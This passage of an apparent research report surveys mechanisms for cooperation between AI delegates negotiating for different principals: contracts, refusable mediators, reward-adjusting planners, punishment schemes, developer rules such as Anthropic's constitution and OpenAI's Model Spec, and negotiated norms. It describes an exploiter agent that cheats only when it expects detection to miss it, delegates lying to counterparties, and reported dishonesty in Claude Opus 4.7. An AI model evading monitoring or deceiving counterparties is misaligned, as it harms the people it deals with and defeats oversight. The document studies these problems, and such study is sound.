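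Yang and Nyarko take the high acceptance rate as a sign that the intermediary regularly found Pareto improvements. It does show that people thought the drafts were no worse for them. But approval is weak evidence of how much a deal is worth, as Project Deal showed. Yang and Nyarko themselves suggest a test in which they can score the value of every term.

Consent also doesn't settle how the parties should divide the new gains. If a draft creates £350 of extra value and gives £340 to the seller and £10 to the buyer, a self-interested buyer will accept. An intermediary that quietly favoured sellers could keep making such offers without being refused. Legal scholars have asked whether a company can be loyal to both its users and its shareholders, and an intermediary also owes loyalty to two users with opposing interests.

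### Contracts that bind agents to pay

An outsider can enforce promises instead of gathering secrets. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract before a game begins. The contract states who will pay whom, and for which actions. If every agent accepts, the payments become part of their rewards; otherwise, the game goes ahead as usual.

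In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each delegate gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose they sign a contract that transfers 2.5 points from a delegate that defects to one that cooperates. A lone defector's payoff falls from 5 to 2.5, less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation. A lone cooperator's payoff rises from 0 to 2.5, more than the 1 point for mutual defection. Each delegate now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and each has reason to sign, since signing leads to 3 points each instead of 1.

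Christoffersen and colleagues trained agents on a version of this game. Agents that could sign contracts reached the highest possible total in groups of two, four and eight. Agents that could only give each other gifts kept defecting, because a gift does not bind anyone in advance.

Payments can also make a change acceptable to someone it would otherwise hurt. In another of the team's simulations, cars approaching a merge lose a little by letting an ambulance past, while the ambulance loses 100 times as much for every moment of delay. No way of driving helps everyone, but the ambulance can pay the cars to make room. The two self-driving cars in the first section could make a similar bargain. If the one on the empty motorway paid 2 of its 6 points to the one on the beachfront road, each passenger would get 4, instead of the 3 each gets when both cars take the motorway.

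Each agent in these examples judges the contract by its own reward, so the overseer doesn't need to know what anyone's points are worth, but it does need to see who defected. In the simulations, a program monitored every relevant action and changed the rewards automatically, so no agent could break a contract. On a trading platform, someone would have to establish that the seller's delegate had hidden the worn gearbox and then collect the payment.

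Christoffersen and colleagues prove that rational agents always reach the highest total reward if they can observe everything and write sufficiently detailed contracts. Their proof also shows that one side can take the whole gain. The seller's delegate would earn 1 point without a contract and 3 by cooperating, so the buyer's delegate can demand a signing fee of up to 2 points. If it demands the full 2, the buyer ends up with 5 points and the seller with 1, the same as without a contract. The highest total is no longer guaranteed if more than one agent can propose contracts. A platform could cap signing fees to make the split fairer, but the cap might rule out some useful contracts.

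### Mediators that agents can refuse

A contract leaves each agent in control of its own moves. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), agents can instead hand control to a mediator, which acts for everyone who has joined. Any agent may decline and act for itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can follow a rule of cooperating if both delegates have joined and defecting if only one has. If both join, each gets 3. If one joins and the other defects, each gets 1, as if both had defected. Joining is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other delegate joins too. In the experiment, both agents learned to join almost every time.

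Larger groups are harder, because an agent can stay out and profit from the others' cooperation. Suppose three agents each have 1 unit to keep or put into a fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among all three. If all of them contribute, each gains 1. If two contribute, they gain ⅓ each while the third gains 4/3. A mediator that maximises its members' total gain will contribute their money whenever two agents have joined, so the third does better by staying out.

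Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained the mediator under two conditions. Members must do at least as well as they would by leaving, and agents outside must do no better than they would by joining. When one of three agents stays out, the mediator should contribute only three quarters of the time. This reduces that agent's average gain from 4/3 to 1, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator came close, contributing 77 per cent of the time.

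With ten agents, the simple mediator achieved 0.5 per cent of the best possible result, and the one trained under the two conditions achieved 83 per cent.

In another of their games, the right to refuse changes an overseer's choice. Each player gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate, but the second player can also sacrifice its own payoff, which leaves it with nothing and gives the first player 5. A mediator that maximises the total payoff always chooses the sacrifice, since 5 is more than 4. The second player learns to refuse the mediator, and both players end up with 1. The mediator trained under the two conditions chose cooperation about 60 per cent of the time and sacrifice about 40 per cent. The first player averages roughly 3.2 and the second 1.2, so both have a reason to join. The total is lower than an overseer with full control could achieve, but neither player is worse off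 than without a mediator. The second player gains very little, much like the agent that signs someone else's contract.

The mediator learned from the players' true rewards. If it learned from the parties' own labels instead, a party could gain by exaggerating how well it would do alone, because the mediator must offer every member at least that much.

### A planner that adjusts rewards

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) uses a planner that agents cannot opt out of, though they can refuse a contract or a mediator. The planner observes the agents' actions and raises or lowers their rewards to try to maximize the total of their original rewards. Each agent still learns from its own payoff, which now includes the planner's adjustments.

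Their version of the prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defecting always earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, so a bonus of slightly more than 1 for cooperating is enough to reverse the incentive. The planner chooses its adjustments by predicting how each one will change the players' next step of learning. It rewards cooperation while cooperation is rare and switches to penalising defection once cooperation is common, so it seldom has to add or subtract points.

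By the end of training, both players cooperated in 0.004 per cent of games without the planner and 98.7 per cent with it. But when Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off and let the players continue learning, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48 per cent. The players had learned to respond to the incentives, so their behaviour changed when the incentives did. A delegate trained this way on one platform might therefore learn to defect on another that has no planner.

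The result was different in Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation gives each player its highest payoff but cooperating alone brings nothing. Players can settle on mutual defection because neither trusts the other. The planner raised mutual cooperation from almost zero to 99.1 per cent, and it stayed at that level after the planner was gone. So a temporary outsider can be enough when the parties need help to reach an equilibrium they all prefer, but not when each has a lasting reason to defect.

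The planner also needs accurate information. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation reached only 61.3 per cent when the planner estimated the players' expected rewards from their play instead of calculating them exactly. Because the planner aims for the highest total reward, it could also leave one party with a loss if it had enough power. The conditions on the mediator are meant to prevent this.

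### Agreeing on a welfare function and punishing departures

The parties could also cooperate without an outside enforcer. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020, Center on Long-Term Risk) describes a scheme for principals who train their agents separately. The principals agree on a welfare function, such as the sum of their rewards, and on a method of learning to maximise it. Each then deploys an agent that follows the agreed method and watches for signs that the other agent is not.

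It is hard for an agent to tell cheating from bad luck or ordinary experimentation, because it sees the other agent's moves but not the strategy behind them. Clifton and Riché's agent therefore compares two explanations of those moves. The first assumes that the other agent is learning to maximise the agreed function, and the second allows for any behaviour. If the first fits clearly worse, the agent spends the next episode of 20 moves trying to lower the other's reward, then cooperates again.

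Two such agents learned to cooperate with each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation is worth −1 a move and mutual defection −2. The researchers also built an exploiter that tries to predict what the test will miss and cheats only when it expects to go undetected. The results depended on how suspicious the agent was.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
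|---|---|---|---|
| suspicious | suspicious | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| lenient | lenient | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| suspicious | exploiter expecting a lenient test | −0.91 | −1.81 |
| lenient | exploiter expecting a lenient test | −1.41 | −0.98 |

Suspicious agents seem to lose a little to false alarms when they meet each other, but the averages are uncertain by up to 0.1, so the size of that loss is unclear. Lenient agents lose more to an exploiter. These figures cover 4,000 moves. Over longer periods even the exploiters learned to cooperate, but that is little help to a seller who meets each buyer only once.

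Punishment also hurts the agent that carries it out. Against a simple selfish learner, the agent kept punishing and its own payoff stayed low. A principal who saw that record might label the punishment a mistake, even though the scheme depends on the threat of it. An outside platform that can read both delegates' instructions and logs has better evidence of cheating than either delegate, so it could reduce both false alarms and missed offences.

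Each agent must also know the other's rewards, which is another weakness. If the principals report those rewards themselves, each can gain by misreporting them. Clifton and Riché acknowledge this and suggest mechanism design to encourage honesty, but this would bring back all the difficulties of strategyproof rules.

The principals must also agree on the welfare function. Cooperation collapsed when Stastny and colleagues paired agents that followed different ones. Parties who insist only on impartiality can still rule out some outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, two friends can meet at a concert that gives them 15 and 10 points or at one that gives them 1 and 11. No impartial rule would choose the second concert, because the total is lower and the person who gets less is worse off.

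Delegates may also disagree about the facts, such as whether the other side would carry out a threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes that agents agree on an explicit model of their situation, including the probability each assigns to the other's possible private circumstances, before they apply a bargaining rule. This would not help agents that had already committed to incompatible demands. Clifton, who also wrote that overview, doubted that the punishing algorithm had much practical use and valued it mainly for exposing the strategic problems.

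### Goals from the principal, limits from the developer

AI companies already divide the work between principals and outsiders, though less formally. The person using a delegate sets its goal, and the company that trained it limits how it may treat everyone else.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to help the people it works for and society, without doing anything unsafe, unethical or deceptive. Anthropic uses "principal" more broadly than this report does. As The Decoder explains, Claude's principals include Anthropic and the businesses that build products on the model, as well as users.

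The other side in a negotiation is not a principal. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards that person, but not to represent their interests. A seller's delegate that follows this rule can ask for £9,700 and keep the £8,000 minimum secret, but it can't falsely tell the buyer that the gearbox is new. According to Lawfare, Anthropic wants its core values to take precedence over what users intend, so the seller should not be able to override the rule by instructing the delegate to lie.

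OpenAI's *Model Spec* makes a similar division. Its 2025 versions rank OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on the model, and rank those businesses' instructions above the user's. Text from other sources, such as a web page or a quoted document, has no authority by default. A seller's delegate following this principle should treat a buyer's message as information about what the buyer wants, not as an order to lower the price.

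Under this arrangement, the developer doesn't have to judge what the van is worth. The seller's labels can train the delegate to pursue the seller's goals, and the developer's labels can penalize lies and threats. But the two sets of labels will sometimes conflict, and the developer has to decide how much a lie counts against a better price. With a fixed penalty, a profitable enough lie could still score well. The developer could instead make honesty a requirement and reject every dishonest negotiation, however good the result for the seller.

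Written principles do not guarantee this behaviour, as Anthropic's trouble with dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 showed. They also do not settle hard cases. A seller's delegate that does not mention a worn gearbox has not lied, but whether it has been honest and considerate depends on what the buyer asked and what the law requires a seller to disclose.

The developer is not a fully neutral overseer either. Principals pay for their delegates and can switch to a competitor, but the people those delegates deal with are often not customers. Commercial pressure therefore gives the developer more reason to relax its protections for these people than its protections for principals.

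### Norms that both sides could accept

One answer is to let the people affected help set the limits. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue against using either one person's preferences or a combined score for everyone as the training target. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, and that the people with a stake in that role negotiate those standards.

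They argue in part that preferences leave out much of what people value. A record that the seller prefers £9,700 to £8,500 doesn't show whether the seller would lie to get the higher price. People also hold values that they can't easily trade off against each other on a single scale. And even a perfect record of someone's preferences wouldn't establish which of those preferences other people should have to accept.

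Agreeing on standards is easier for the parties than agreeing on outcomes. A buyer and a seller will never rank possible prices in the same order, but both may accept that delegates should disclose known defects and keep promises. The veil-of-ignorance experiments suggest that people should settle such standards before any of them has a particular van to sell.

In training, the principals would still provide the labels about their own goals, while trained reviewers would check whether each delegate had kept to the agreed standards. The reviewers would not need an opinion about the right price.

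Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument is philosophical, not experimental, and much depends on who takes part in the agreement. A dealer with a thousand vans has more bargaining power than someone who buys one every ten years, and could hold out for weak disclosure rules. A developer could ask what people would accept if they bargained as equals, but someone would have to judge what that is, which again relies on an overseer's opinion. The agreement may also leave out some of the people it affects. Two shopkeepers could agree that their pricing agents should never start a price war, and both agents could follow that standard perfectly while customers overpaid.
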